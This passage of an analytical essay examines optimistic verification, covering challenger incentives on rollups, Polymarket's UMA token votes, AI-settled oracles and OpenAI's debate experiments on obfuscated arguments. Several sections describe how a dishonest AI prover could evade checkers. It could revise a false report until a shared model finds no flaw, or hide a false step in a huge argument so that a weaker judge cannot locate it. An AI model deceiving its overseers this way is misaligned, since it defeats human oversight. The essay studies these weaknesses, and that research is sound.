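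In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) expected such irregular pay to drive challengers into pools. They proposed giving each task to two or more randomly chosen provers, paying them all and comparing their answers. With two provers, an attacker with a sixth of the accounts would control both at most 2.8% of the time. Comparing answers wouldn't work for the medical report, because two honest reviewers would write different arguments.

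Planting errors transfers better because it doesn't require re-execution. An editor could insert a false step into some reports, pay whoever finds it, and then restore the original. In the inspection game, always checking is worthwhile if the fraction of reports with planted errors exceeds $c/(dR)$. With the original numbers, this threshold is 2% when $d$ = 1 and 20% when $d$ = 0.1. Readers wouldn't accept deliberate errors in a fifth of reports, so the editor would have to raise the reward instead.

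Planted errors would also give an estimate of $d$, because the editor would know how many of them the challengers found. The estimate applies to real lies only if the planted errors are equally hard to find. Altering one number in a table tests how well challengers compare tables, but a dishonest prover may have spent weeks on a subtler flaw. Even if planted errors lead challengers to read every report, lying is still profitable when $d$ = 0.1 and the bond is only 1,000.

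Landis raises a practical difficulty as well. If only certain provers plant errors, challengers may check only the claims of those provers.

### Tests, samples and salaries

An attention test checks the challengers instead of the claims. In the version that *Looking for Attention* describes, the rollup's contract occasionally picks a challenger at random after the prover posts a result. The challenger must supply the two hashes directly beneath the top of the prover's hash tree, which somebody who has run the computation will know. A challenger who doesn't answer in time pays a penalty. Staying attentive pays if

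$$c \le \frac{\pi_a}{N} \times \text{penalty},$$

where $\pi_a$ is the chance of a test in each period and $N$ is the number of challengers. With 10 challengers, a cost of about $0.14 per ten-minute period and a penalty of $498, testing in 0.28% of periods is enough. Each challenger then faces a test about once every 25 days.

Such tests can reward copying. In *One Node, Two Roles*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out that one operator can run the computation once and collect payments under many names. They also criticise Proof of Diligence, a scheme by Sheng, Rana and colleagues that pays watchers for proofs of their work, because a watcher who gets the right hash from another can produce a valid proof without doing the work. Anchuri and colleagues studied a scheme that requires separate, costly work for each name. On Arbitrum One, at the default setting, rewards that don't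 fall as more names register support at most two independent operators. With 16 times as much data to process in each proof, they support up to 29.

No similar test exists for whether a challenger has read an argument carefully. A challenger can answer questions about the report's contents, perhaps from a summary, without considering whether the patients are comparable. *Looking for Attention* also assumes that an attentive challenger always detects fraud, but an attentive doctor may miss it.

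Random sampling doesn't depend on volunteers, because the system orders some of the checks. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the gain from lying. When a successful attack brings in 24 times the bond, Landis's formula requires checks on more than 96% of claims, which saves little over checking them all. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) find much lower rates for AI inference, because they assume a dishonest server gains only its normal fee without doing the work. If the fee and penalty together are 100 times the cost of a run, and a tenth of the servers collude, a second server has to repeat just over 1.1% of the runs.

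Zhang and Wang assume that independent servers never produce the same wrong answer. This is plausible for servers that fake a computation, but much less plausible for two reviewers who trained at the same hospital or two copies of one model.

The simplest remedy is to pay challengers a salary. Shi and Joo suggest subsidised challengers, whom the system pays to investigate whether or not they expect a profit. If they read every claim, the verifier's dilemma disappears. The prover then has no reason to lie if $d$ = 1, but with $d$ = 0.1 and a bond of 1,000 it would still lie every time. Somebody also has to fund the challengers and judge whether they work carefully. The difficulty of judging their work led Teutsch and Reitwießner to plant errors.

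### Provers who challenge themselves

A prover can also take the reward meant for challengers. In *Hollow Victory*, Lee (2025) describes a dishonest prover who secretly controls a challenger's account. When an honest challenger objects, the prover has the second account object too and lets it win first. The prover's bond then goes to the second account, minus whatever share the system keeps. If the winner receives the whole bond, the prover loses almost nothing by lying, and the honest challenger earns nothing for its work.

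In the inspection game, a caught prover who also collects the challenger's reward loses $B - R$ instead of $B$. If the winner receives half the bond and $d$ = 0.1, the smallest bond that can deter lying doubles from 9,000 to 18,000. Most systems therefore face a tradeoff, because a larger reward attracts challengers but also lets a lying prover recover more of the bond.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) show in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* that if only the first successful challenger gets paid, a prover who controls the order of messages can always keep honest challengers from being paid. To prevent this, they propose paying everyone who submits a valid challenge and destroying the rest of the bond. Suppose 30 challengers each spend 10, and the prover controls 10 of them. With a bond of 500, the system can pay out 300 and destroy 200. Each challenger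 then recovers the 10 spent, while the prover gets back 100 of the bond and loses the other 400.

This protects challengers when a claim is false. It doesn't pay them for reading true claims, so the verifier's dilemma remains. It also works best when a program can check the objections. If thirty people object to a medical report, they may make thirty different criticisms, and someone would have to decide which are valid.

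### Frivolous objections and exhausted challengers

A challenger's bond discourages baseless objections, but it also discourages sincere objections from people who are unsure. A challenger who stands to win $R$ and lose a bond $K$ profits on average only if the chance of winning exceeds $K/(R+K)$, which is 50% when the two sums are equal. A doctor who is 40% sure that the two groups of patients aren't comparable will then say nothing, although anyone about to take the treatment would want to know. This hardly matters for computations, because a challenger who has re-run the program is practically certain whether the result is wrong.

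Some people may object in order to cause delay. A false answer can serve the same purpose. In an example from Teutsch and Reitwießner, someone who would lose 1,000 ether if a result became final could sacrifice a 10-ether bond to hold it up. A drug company might similarly object to a favourable report on a competitor's treatment if the delay was worth more than the bond. The bond has to reflect the value of the delay, which whoever sets it usually can't know.

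Koch and Reitwießner mention a subtler use of losing challenges, in which an attacker repeatedly challenges a false answer and loses on purpose until genuine challengers get bored. For reasoning, one bad objection might be enough. An accomplice could attack the faulty step with a weak argument and lose, and later readers might think the matter settled. The system would have to let others raise the same point with better arguments, but every such rule gives time-wasters another chance.

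Honest challengers can also run out of money. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, by a developer of the rollup system Cartesi, observes that an attacker on a rollup may win billions while the defender wins none of it, so the attacker can afford to spend far more in a long dispute. The post criticises Arbitrum's BoLD system, in which a defender fights all opponents at once and needs computers, space on the blockchain and bonds for each fight. A higher bond makes each attack more expensive but keeps out ordinary challengers. If hardware and fees come to $1,000, the post calculates that giving the defender a tenfold advantage at each of BoLD's three levels requires a top bond of $1 million, and that a hundredfold advantage requires $1 billion. The author works on a competing design, but Base gave a similar warning about its own old system.

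Attackers might also bribe the operators that assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out an honest challenger's messages, a tactic that *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* analyses.

An attacker could overwhelm challengers by posting more written reports than they can read. Suppose challengers would find any flaw in a report they read, but can read only 100 reports a week. If a prover posts 1,000 false reports in a week, the chance of catching each one drops from 100% to 10%, and the smallest bond that would deter a lie worth 1,000 rises from nothing to 9,000 per report. AI makes this attack easier, though it may also make reading faster. Shi and Joo expect better models to push the cost of challenging towards zero and the chance of detection towards one, but better models will also help dishonest provers write more convincing reports.

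### Ten challengers with one blind spot

If each challenger has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of ten would find it 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). With seven challengers, the figure is 52%, which is enough for a bond of 1,000 to deter a lie worth 1,000, as long as someone pays all seven to read every report.

If the ten are copies of one language model, they may all miss the same flaws, and the chance of detection can stay near 10%. Shi and Joo recognise this danger for judges and require a minimum of independence and diversity among them. Their rule of thumb, that more judges with bonds make a system safer, holds only if the judges make different mistakes. Anchuri and colleagues had to distinguish independent operators from names on a list, but for computations this affects only whether anyone does the work, because one operator who runs the program correctly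 will find the error. For reasoning, even ten separate companies that each read the report in good faith may miss the same flaw if they all rely on the same model.

A dishonest prover can exploit this by having the same model check a false report for errors before posting it, and revising the report until the model finds none. Against challengers who rely on that model, $d$ may then be close to zero, and no affordable bond will make up for it.

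## Who settles a dispute that no program can settle?

The calculations about bonds and rewards assumed that the judge always rules correctly. This is nearly true on a rollup, but the people or models who judge whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare can be mistaken, biased or bribed. The betting site Polymarket has tried this kind of judging with real money at stake.

### How UMA settles a bet

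On Polymarket, people bet on questions in ordinary language, such as whether Donald Trump will talk to Xi Jinping in March. Each share pays $1 if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. For most questions, Polymarket leaves the ruling to UMA, a separate system that uses optimistic verification.

According to Polymarket, a prover proposes an answer once the outcome is known and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands and the prover gets the bond back with a reward. A challenger must post an equal bond. The first challenge only leads to a new proposal, which filters out simple mistakes. If someone challenges the second proposal, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token debate the evidence in an online chatroom for a day or two and then vote. A dispute takes four to six days. In principle anyone can propose an answer, but The Block's *UMA's oracle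 update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a move to restrict proposals to approved provers.

A voter's influence is proportional to the number of tokens they have deposited. Voters first submit a hash of their vote and reveal the vote a day later. To win, an answer needs more than 65% of the vote and at least 5 million tokens behind it, according to the Polymarket Guide. If no answer meets both thresholds, the vote moves to another round. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners, as UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains.

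UMA can't compare votes with the truth, so it compares them with each other. The idea is that strangers who want to agree will find it easiest to agree on the truth. This assumption is reasonable when the question is the score of a football match. When the evidence is mixed, voters have more reason to guess what the largest token holders will do.

The Trump–Xi question, on which about $12 million depended, shows how this can happen. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, published in *Barron's*, that the odds of "Yes" rose to 96.5% without fresh news, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the vote had announced a "Yes" in the chatroom. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters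 switched sides, and "No" won.

A panel of doctors paid this way would have a reason to give the conventional answer about the patients. A doctor who noticed a flaw the others had missed would lose money by reporting it.

Few claims reach a vote. UMA (2025) reported that 98.2% of claims went undisputed and that more than 80% of disputes were about proposals made too early, which leaves about 0.4% of claims disputed over their accuracy. The absence of a dispute is fairly good evidence that a claim is correct when thousands of bettors can look up the answer and some of them would lose money if the claim were wrong. Polymarket once refunded traders because it firmly believed that a vote had come out wrong, although UMA stated that its voters always converge on the truth.

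### A captured vote and an unclear question

Two disputes from 2025 show different ways a judge can fail. In March, traders had $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* reports that one holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a "Yes" although there was no evidence of a deal. A quarter of the vote isn't enough to win, so others must have voted the same way. Some may have done so because they expected the large holder to win and didn't want to pay the penalty. The question was clear enough that a competent judge with no money at stake should have answered it correctly.

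The other bet was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he wore an outfit that the BBC and the *New York Post* called a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. Gensyn recounts that the first answer was "Yes" and that token holders overturned it, arguing that a similar outfit had once counted as "not a suit". The market's trading volume had reached $237 million. Honest judges with no bets might also have disagreed, since the rules didn't make clear what counts as a suit.

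Replacing the voters would have helped with the minerals deal, and clearer wording would have helped with the suit. The two problems can occur together, because an unclear question lets a voter who has bet on the outcome make a plausible case for either answer.

Disputes over unclear questions have continued. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that traders disputed a bet on peace with Iran because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket's American platform was "live" once the company had opened it to a small group of testers.

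### Who votes, and what a vote costs

In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of UMA's voters, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed bets since January and noted that nothing stops token holders from voting on their own bets. According to Finance Magnates' summary of the findings, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

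Bloomberg's analysis attributed half of the voting power to nine wallets. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* adds that votes settled about 230 contracts in April 2026, with over $1 billion in trading volume, and that promised reforms of UMA's governance were on hold.

Devor found conflicts of interest more often than the *Journal* did. In a random sample of 50 markets that went to a vote, 36 had voters with active bets on the outcome, and these voters always voted in line with their bets. That doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who believes the answer is "Yes" would bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these votes had not changed any result. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit alleges the process is open to manipulation.

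Large majorities don't settle the matter either, because near-unanimity is weaker evidence when the system fines dissenters than it would be if voters faced no penalty for disagreeing. In June 2026, 98.6% of the voting power backed "No" on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes a backlash among traders, though the voters may well have been right.

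UMA's *Known Issues* says that for the system to be secure, corrupting the vote must cost more than it earns. In May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, so 65% of them would have cost about $30 million at the market price. Buying that many would push the price up, and a blatantly false ruling would then reduce the tokens' value. The $1 billion in trading volume also overstates what an attacker could win, because the same shares change hands repeatedly. Still, the margin doesn't look large for bets of this size.

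Bribery may be much cheaper than buying tokens. UMA discusses a variant of the "P + epsilon" attack, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described. Suppose each voter earns 1 for siding with the majority and 0 otherwise. A briber promises 1.1 to anyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the true answer wins:

| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | 1 | 0 |
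| Vote for the false answer | 1.1 | 1 |

Voting for the false answer pays more in both cases. If the voters care only about these payments and trust the briber, they all vote for it, so it wins and the briber owes nothing.

### Letting a fixed model answer first

Gensyn proposes having a language model give the first answer, which only a large majority of token holders could overturn. The company has an interest in the idea because it runs a rival betting platform that uses AI to settle bets (The Block, *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, 2026).

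Its argument rests on a short calculation. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the first answer is wrong, and $\alpha$ the share of votes needed to overturn it. Suppose an attacker wants a false answer to win, and every other voter knows the true answer and votes for it.

If the first answer is right, the attacker has to overturn it, which takes a share $\alpha$ of the votes. Gensyn measures the ease of an attack as 1 minus the share it needs, here $1-\alpha$. If the first answer is already wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes just over $1-\alpha$ of the votes, so the ease is $\alpha$. Gensyn weights each by its probability and calls the larger result the *vulnerability*:

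$$\delta = \max\{(1-\epsilon)(1-\alpha),\ \epsilon\alpha\}.$$

If attackers can manipulate the first answer, as they can when a prover holds bets, the designer has to allow for any value of $\epsilon$. The worst cases are $\delta = 1-\alpha$ when $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = \alpha$ when $\epsilon = 1$. Raising the threshold $\alpha$ reduces the first and increases the second, so the best choice is $\alpha = 1/2$, with a vulnerability of 1/2.

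If nobody can influence the first answer, $\epsilon$ is a fixed number. As $\alpha$ rises, the first term in the formula falls and the second grows, so the larger of them is smallest where they are equal:

$$(1-\epsilon)(1-\alpha) = \epsilon\alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha = 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \delta = \epsilon(1-\epsilon).$$

For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.0475.

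The fall from 0.5 to 0.0475 sounds like a tenfold improvement in safety, but neither figure is the probability of a false verdict. That probability depends on how many votes the attacker has. It follows from Gensyn's own assumptions:

| Attacker's share of the votes | False verdicts if half the votes can overturn any first answer | False verdicts if overturning takes 95% and the model errs 5% of the time |
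|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | None | None |
| 5% to 50% | None | 5% |
| 50% to 95% | All | 5% |
| Over 95% | All | All |

Gensyn's rule is much better against an attacker with 60% of the votes and worse against one with 6%. The voter who announced a "Yes" on the Trump–Xi question had enough votes to protect any mistake the model made. UMA's actual rule also differs from the simple majority in Gensyn's comparison. An attacker needs more than 65% of the votes to impose a false answer, but about 35% is enough to stop any answer from winning.

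The assumption that all the other voters are right matters even more. If a tenth of them honestly misread the evidence, only 90% will vote to correct a wrong answer, and the wrong answer will stand even with no attacker. The calculation also assumes that a true answer exists. Gensyn leaves open what "ground truth" would mean for a question like the one about the suit.

A fixed model is harder to bribe than a token holder. Gensyn would commit to the model's weights and prompt before betting opens, so that the answer can't depend on who has bet what. This makes the model neutral, but Gensyn notes that neutrality doesn't guarantee accuracy. Attackers can also still tamper with what the model reads. Gensyn gives the example of a bet on the temperature in Paris in April 2026, which depended on one airport sensor whose readings disagreed with those of all the other local weather services. A trader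 made more than $21,000 from the bet, and the authorities are investigating whether someone heated the sensor.

Fixing the model in advance also lets traders test it and bet where they expect it to err. Gensyn acknowledges that predictable errors make attacks cheap. It suggests auditing the model on past questions and lowering the threshold when the model is less sure, for example to 70% when it is 70% confident. The lower threshold works only if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

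UMA has tested its own model, the Optimistic Truth Bot, alongside its human provers. The bot rejects an answer if market prices imply at least 85% confidence in the opposite one (UMA, 2025). This check catches some mistakes, but it makes the answer depend on the bets, so a trader who could push the price far enough could block a correct answer.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

A judge who has no stake in the outcome and takes no bribes can still do harm through ordinary mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 2% of 10,000 claims are false, every claim is challenged, and the judge upholds 90% of valid challenges and 10% of invalid ones. The judge rejects 180 of the 200 false claims, but also 980 of the 9,800 true ones. Only 180 of the 1,160 upheld challenges, about 16%, are valid.

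Only 0.2% of the claims that survive are false, down from 2%. But the system gets 1,000 claims wrong in total, whereas accepting every claim would have got only 200 wrong. That may be worthwhile if accepting a dangerous treatment is far worse than rejecting a useful one, but it isn't if the two mistakes are about equally bad.

The same arithmetic shows how much different remedies would help:

| Arrangement | False claims rejected (of 200) | True claims rejected (of 9,800) | Upheld challenges that are right | Claims decided wrongly |
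|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenges | 0 | 0 | – | 200 |
| All claims challenged, one judge | 180 | 980 | 16% | 1,000 |
| All claims challenged, majority of three judges | 194 | 274 | 41% | 280 |
| All claims challenged, two judges must both uphold | 162 | 98 | 62% | 136 |
| All false and 5% of true claims challenged, one judge | 180 | 49 | 79% | 69 |
| All false and 5% of true claims challenged, two judges must both uphold | 162 | 5 | 97% | 43 |

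The largest gain comes from reducing invalid challenges, which is the purpose of a challenger's bond. Polymarket's bonds are probably too small for that in its larger markets. A trader with 100,000 shares in the losing answer gets $100,000 if the verdict flips. Even someone who pays for both challenges risks only $1,500, so challenging is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 1.5%. A judge who wrongly upholds 10% of invalid challenges therefore attracts more of them, because the trader makes an average profit of $8,650. The bonds would have to total about $11,000 to remove that profit, which would keep many honest challengers out.

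The figures for two and three judges are based on judges making mistakes independently, so they are too optimistic when the judges are copies of one model or token holders who follow the same chatroom.

### Appeals, and the option of not deciding

If the loser of a dispute always appeals and the second verdict replaces the first, the outcome is only as reliable as the second judge. Appeals help if the second judge is more reliable than the first, or if a challenge succeeds only when both judges uphold it.

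Gensyn suggests settling disputes in stages, where a cheap model rules first, either party can pay for a more expensive one, and a token vote comes last. Most disputes would end early, which saves money. But anyone with enough at stake will appeal to the last stage, so anyone who had captured that vote would still decide the most valuable cases. Operator lets appeals continue until nobody challenges a ruling, and it depends on its later judges in much the same way. On Polymarket, the company can sometimes act as a further judge, through its clarifications and that one refund. Its rival Kalshi keeps the final say on all its markets, so its customers have to trust Kalshi rather than token holders.

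Judges can also decline to decide. UMA's voters can answer "50-50" or "Too Early" as well as "Yes" or "No", and a vote that falls short of 65% goes to another round. For a literature review, "unresolved" would often be the honest verdict, and readers would learn from it that the experts disagree. When money is at stake, people can abuse this option. If a 50-50 ruling pays half to each side, a trader whose shares are about to become worthless gains 50 cents on each by persuading the voters that the question was unclear.

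### Narrower questions

Judges do better when a question leaves less to interpret. By June 2025, UMA's bot had been right 99.3% of the time on sports results and asset prices, where it could fetch the answer from a data service. It was right 72% of the time on questions such as how many times Trump would say a certain word at a rally, even excluding those whose right answer was "Too Early". Newer models would probably do better on both. Polymarket now uses a data feed to settle bets on whether a price will go up or down, with no proposals or disputes.

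A precise question can still be open to manipulation if a trader can change the fact that determines its answer. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 contracts on whether bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling in the final seconds, and estimated that these moved about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. Polymarket's documentation now specifies an average price over a period, which makes a last-second push less effective.

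Naming a source in advance doesn't prevent every dispute either. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that in December 2026, challengers disputed two "Yes" proposals on whether certain bitcoin wallets would become active, even though the rules specified which company's list of wallets to use.

For the medical report, a client could replace "Are the two groups similar enough to compare?" with "Do their average ages differ by more than five years?" and similar questions about blood pressure and earlier illnesses. Judges would rarely disagree about the answers. But someone has to choose which characteristics to ask about and how large a difference to allow. If the groups differ in something nobody asked about, the comparison can be misleading even if every answer is correct.

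## Can a false argument hide its flaw from every challenger?

Even a judge who never makes mistakes can rule only on a flaw that a challenger has found. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest person can often write an argument that is certainly wrong somewhere, although neither side can tell where. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

### Experts arguing about ice

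Barnes, Christiano and colleagues came across this problem at OpenAI while testing *debate*, a protocol in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and one side's gain is the other's loss. People who knew physics stood in for the models, and people who knew little physics were the judges. *Writeup* describes the first experiments, from late 2019. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The aim was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

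At first the dishonest debaters simply dodged questions. The researchers therefore had the debaters break their arguments into short claims and pursue one disputed claim per round, so that the last round turned on something narrow. The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes recalled a debater who let "the iceberg" include the air bubble in one part of the argument and exclude it in another. To expose such shifts, the researchers let debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent, who did not know how the debate had continued. (A teammate can play the copy when the debaters are human.)

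They found no remedy for arguments that were too big for either debater to understand. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, much as optimistic verification does. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a huge argument that was only slightly wrong.

Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument as one that is invalid because of a few false steps, but so large that a simple search will probably miss them. Neither debater knows where the false steps are, though both know that the conclusion is false.

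### The factors of RSA-2048

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The primes are extremely hard to find, but there are quick tests that show a number is composite without finding its factors. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, because such a test says so, and defends the test in two steps:

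1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so it is enough to rule out factors up to there. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ in that range and claims:

1. There is no prime factor below $X$.
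2. There is no prime factor between $X$ and the square root.

One of these claims is false, and $X$ is chosen so that either is equally likely to be the false one. (Barnes and Christiano set no upper limit in the second claim. The honest debater could then always name a false claim, because one of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it.)

The honest debater can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong. Identifying the wrong claim would halve the range in which the factor could lie, and about a thousand correct answers in a row would find the factor. Bisection fails here because neither side has a correct record to compare the claims with, as a challenger on a rollup does.

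The dishonest debater can also claim that one of the honest argument's two steps is wrong, but that it's impossible to tell which. If both sides break their steps down further, the pattern continues. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is true, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so a judge who checks only a few will probably see no difference.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone for long. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that an error in the proof of the test would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find an error would then be good evidence that the proof is right. The problem arises when the honest debater can't show that any flaw would have been found. This can be hard to show even in mathematics, where people have sometimes believed false proofs for years.

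### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim $F$. The prover picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Together these imply $F$. Exactly one of them is false: the conditional if $A$ is true, and $A$ itself if it isn't. (In formal logic, a conditional with a false premise counts as true.)

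The prover then defends each of the two claims in a similar way. To defend $A$, it picks another uncertain statement $B$ and asserts

$$B \Rightarrow A \quad\text{and}\quad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

If $A$ is true, both claims are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on $B$. So when $A$ is false, each round doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the prover doesn't know which one is false either.

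When an argument is written in ordinary language, the prover looks for a supporting claim that an honest person might plausibly make and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. They published three, and saw no easy way to find the flaws other than looking at every claim. The honest arguments were also unwieldy. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

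This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly demonstrated the problem in experiments. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could get good at writing them. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she considered it plausible that her recipe fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. Irving replied that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Obfuscated arguments certainly exist, but nobody knows how often a dishonest model could produce a convincing one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) nevertheless treats them as the main way debate could fail to give the right result.

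Arguments with hidden flaws can also arise without anyone intending to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer can say where they are.

### What it costs to find the flaw

Suppose the prover has hidden the false step in the 1,000-step medical report in this way. A challenger has time to examine 20 steps closely, and would recognise the false one on reaching it. The challenger can do no better than guess where to look, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says of obfuscated arguments in general. The detection probability is then 20/1,000, or 2%. By the earlier formula for deterrence, the bond must be at least

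$$\frac{1-0.02}{0.02} = 49$$

times what the prover gains from the lie. For a lie worth $1,000, that is $49,000.

More challengers would help, but they would need to coordinate. If 50 of them each pick 20 steps at random, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 64%. If they divide up the steps instead, they are certain to find it, but they must examine the whole report, which takes about 167 hours between them at ten minutes a step. A model could write the report in minutes, and another round of splitting would double the challengers' work. After 20 rounds the report would contain over a million claims, and a challenger who could examine only 20 of them would deter the prover only if the bond were about 52,000 times the gain.

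Shi and Joo base their Operator protocol on the premise that correct results emerge when "exposing error is cheaper than committing it". For an obfuscated argument, exposing the error is harder than committing it. Their assumption that someone can demonstrate any error with finite effort still holds, since 167 hours is finite, but it doesn't make the search worthwhile. Limiting the protocol to tasks whose errors people can feasibly expose, as they suggest, isn't enough either. Whether RSA-2048 is composite is an easy question, yet the dishonest debater still found an argument about it whose flaw was nearly impossible to find. The protocol would also have to limit the arguments that provers may use.

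A challenger could ignore the report's steps and present separate evidence that the treatment doesn't work. This may succeed if the evidence is short, such as one large, well-run trial. But if the challenger's case is also long, the prover can answer that it must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge again has to compare two arguments that nobody can search for mistakes.

### Soundness or completeness

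It is possible to keep false arguments out by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw, but then honest provers lose too. How the system fails depends on what it does when a challenger insists that there is a flaw but can't point to it:

| What the system does | False argument with a hidden flaw | True argument of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | Wrongly accepted | Accepted |
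| Rejects the argument | Rejected | Wrongly rejected |
| Has every step checked | Rejected | Accepted |

If an argument could contain a flaw that no challenger can find, accepting it loses soundness because the argument may be false, and rejecting it loses completeness because the argument may be correct. Checking every step preserves both properties if the checks are reliable, but it eliminates the savings that challengers were meant to provide.

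Barnes and Jacob Pfau discussed this under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, which presented a new debate protocol designed to resist obfuscated arguments. Barnes admired the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. Pfau asked why not, suggesting that even if she had already known that they threatened only completeness, most other people who knew of the problem probably hadn't, so the result should be significant for them. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. She said the question in the original post on the problem was how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and that nothing in it denied that one could stay sound by ignoring anything that looked obfuscated. She added that the new protocol didn't solve the examples in that post.

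They seem to agree on the facts but differ over how much the loss of completeness matters. The fuller paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that the protocol rejects arguments whose conclusions depend too delicately on their parts, because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That description is reasonable if the alternative is trusting a dishonest model, but rejecting a true report can also do harm, such as by keeping an effective treatment from patients. Barnes had told Filan that she worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, since a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

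Optimistic verification accepts obfuscated arguments, so they directly threaten its soundness. An operator could let challengers defeat a report by showing only that it is long and fragile. That would protect readers from false reports, but it would also let a drug company defeat a sound report on a competitor's treatment without finding an error in the report.

### Short arguments and robust ones

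Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. Such an argument is either small enough that the search would find even a single flaw, or so robust that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robust argument. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. The prover says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim fails this test, at least a quarter of the papers the prover counted must be wrong or fail to support the claim, so checking one at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie. But if the prover counts only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one overturns the majority, and a challenger may have to check all 50.

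The difference has a large effect on the bond. The table assumes that a challenger checks 20 parts at random and recognises any false one:

| Argument | False parts needed to overturn it | Chance of finding one | Smallest bond, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps that must all hold | 1 of 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,000 steps that must all hold | 1 of 1,000 | 2% | 49 |
| 50 of 99 papers in support | 1 of 50 | 40% | 1.5 |
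| 66 of 99 papers in support | 17 of 66 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.001 |

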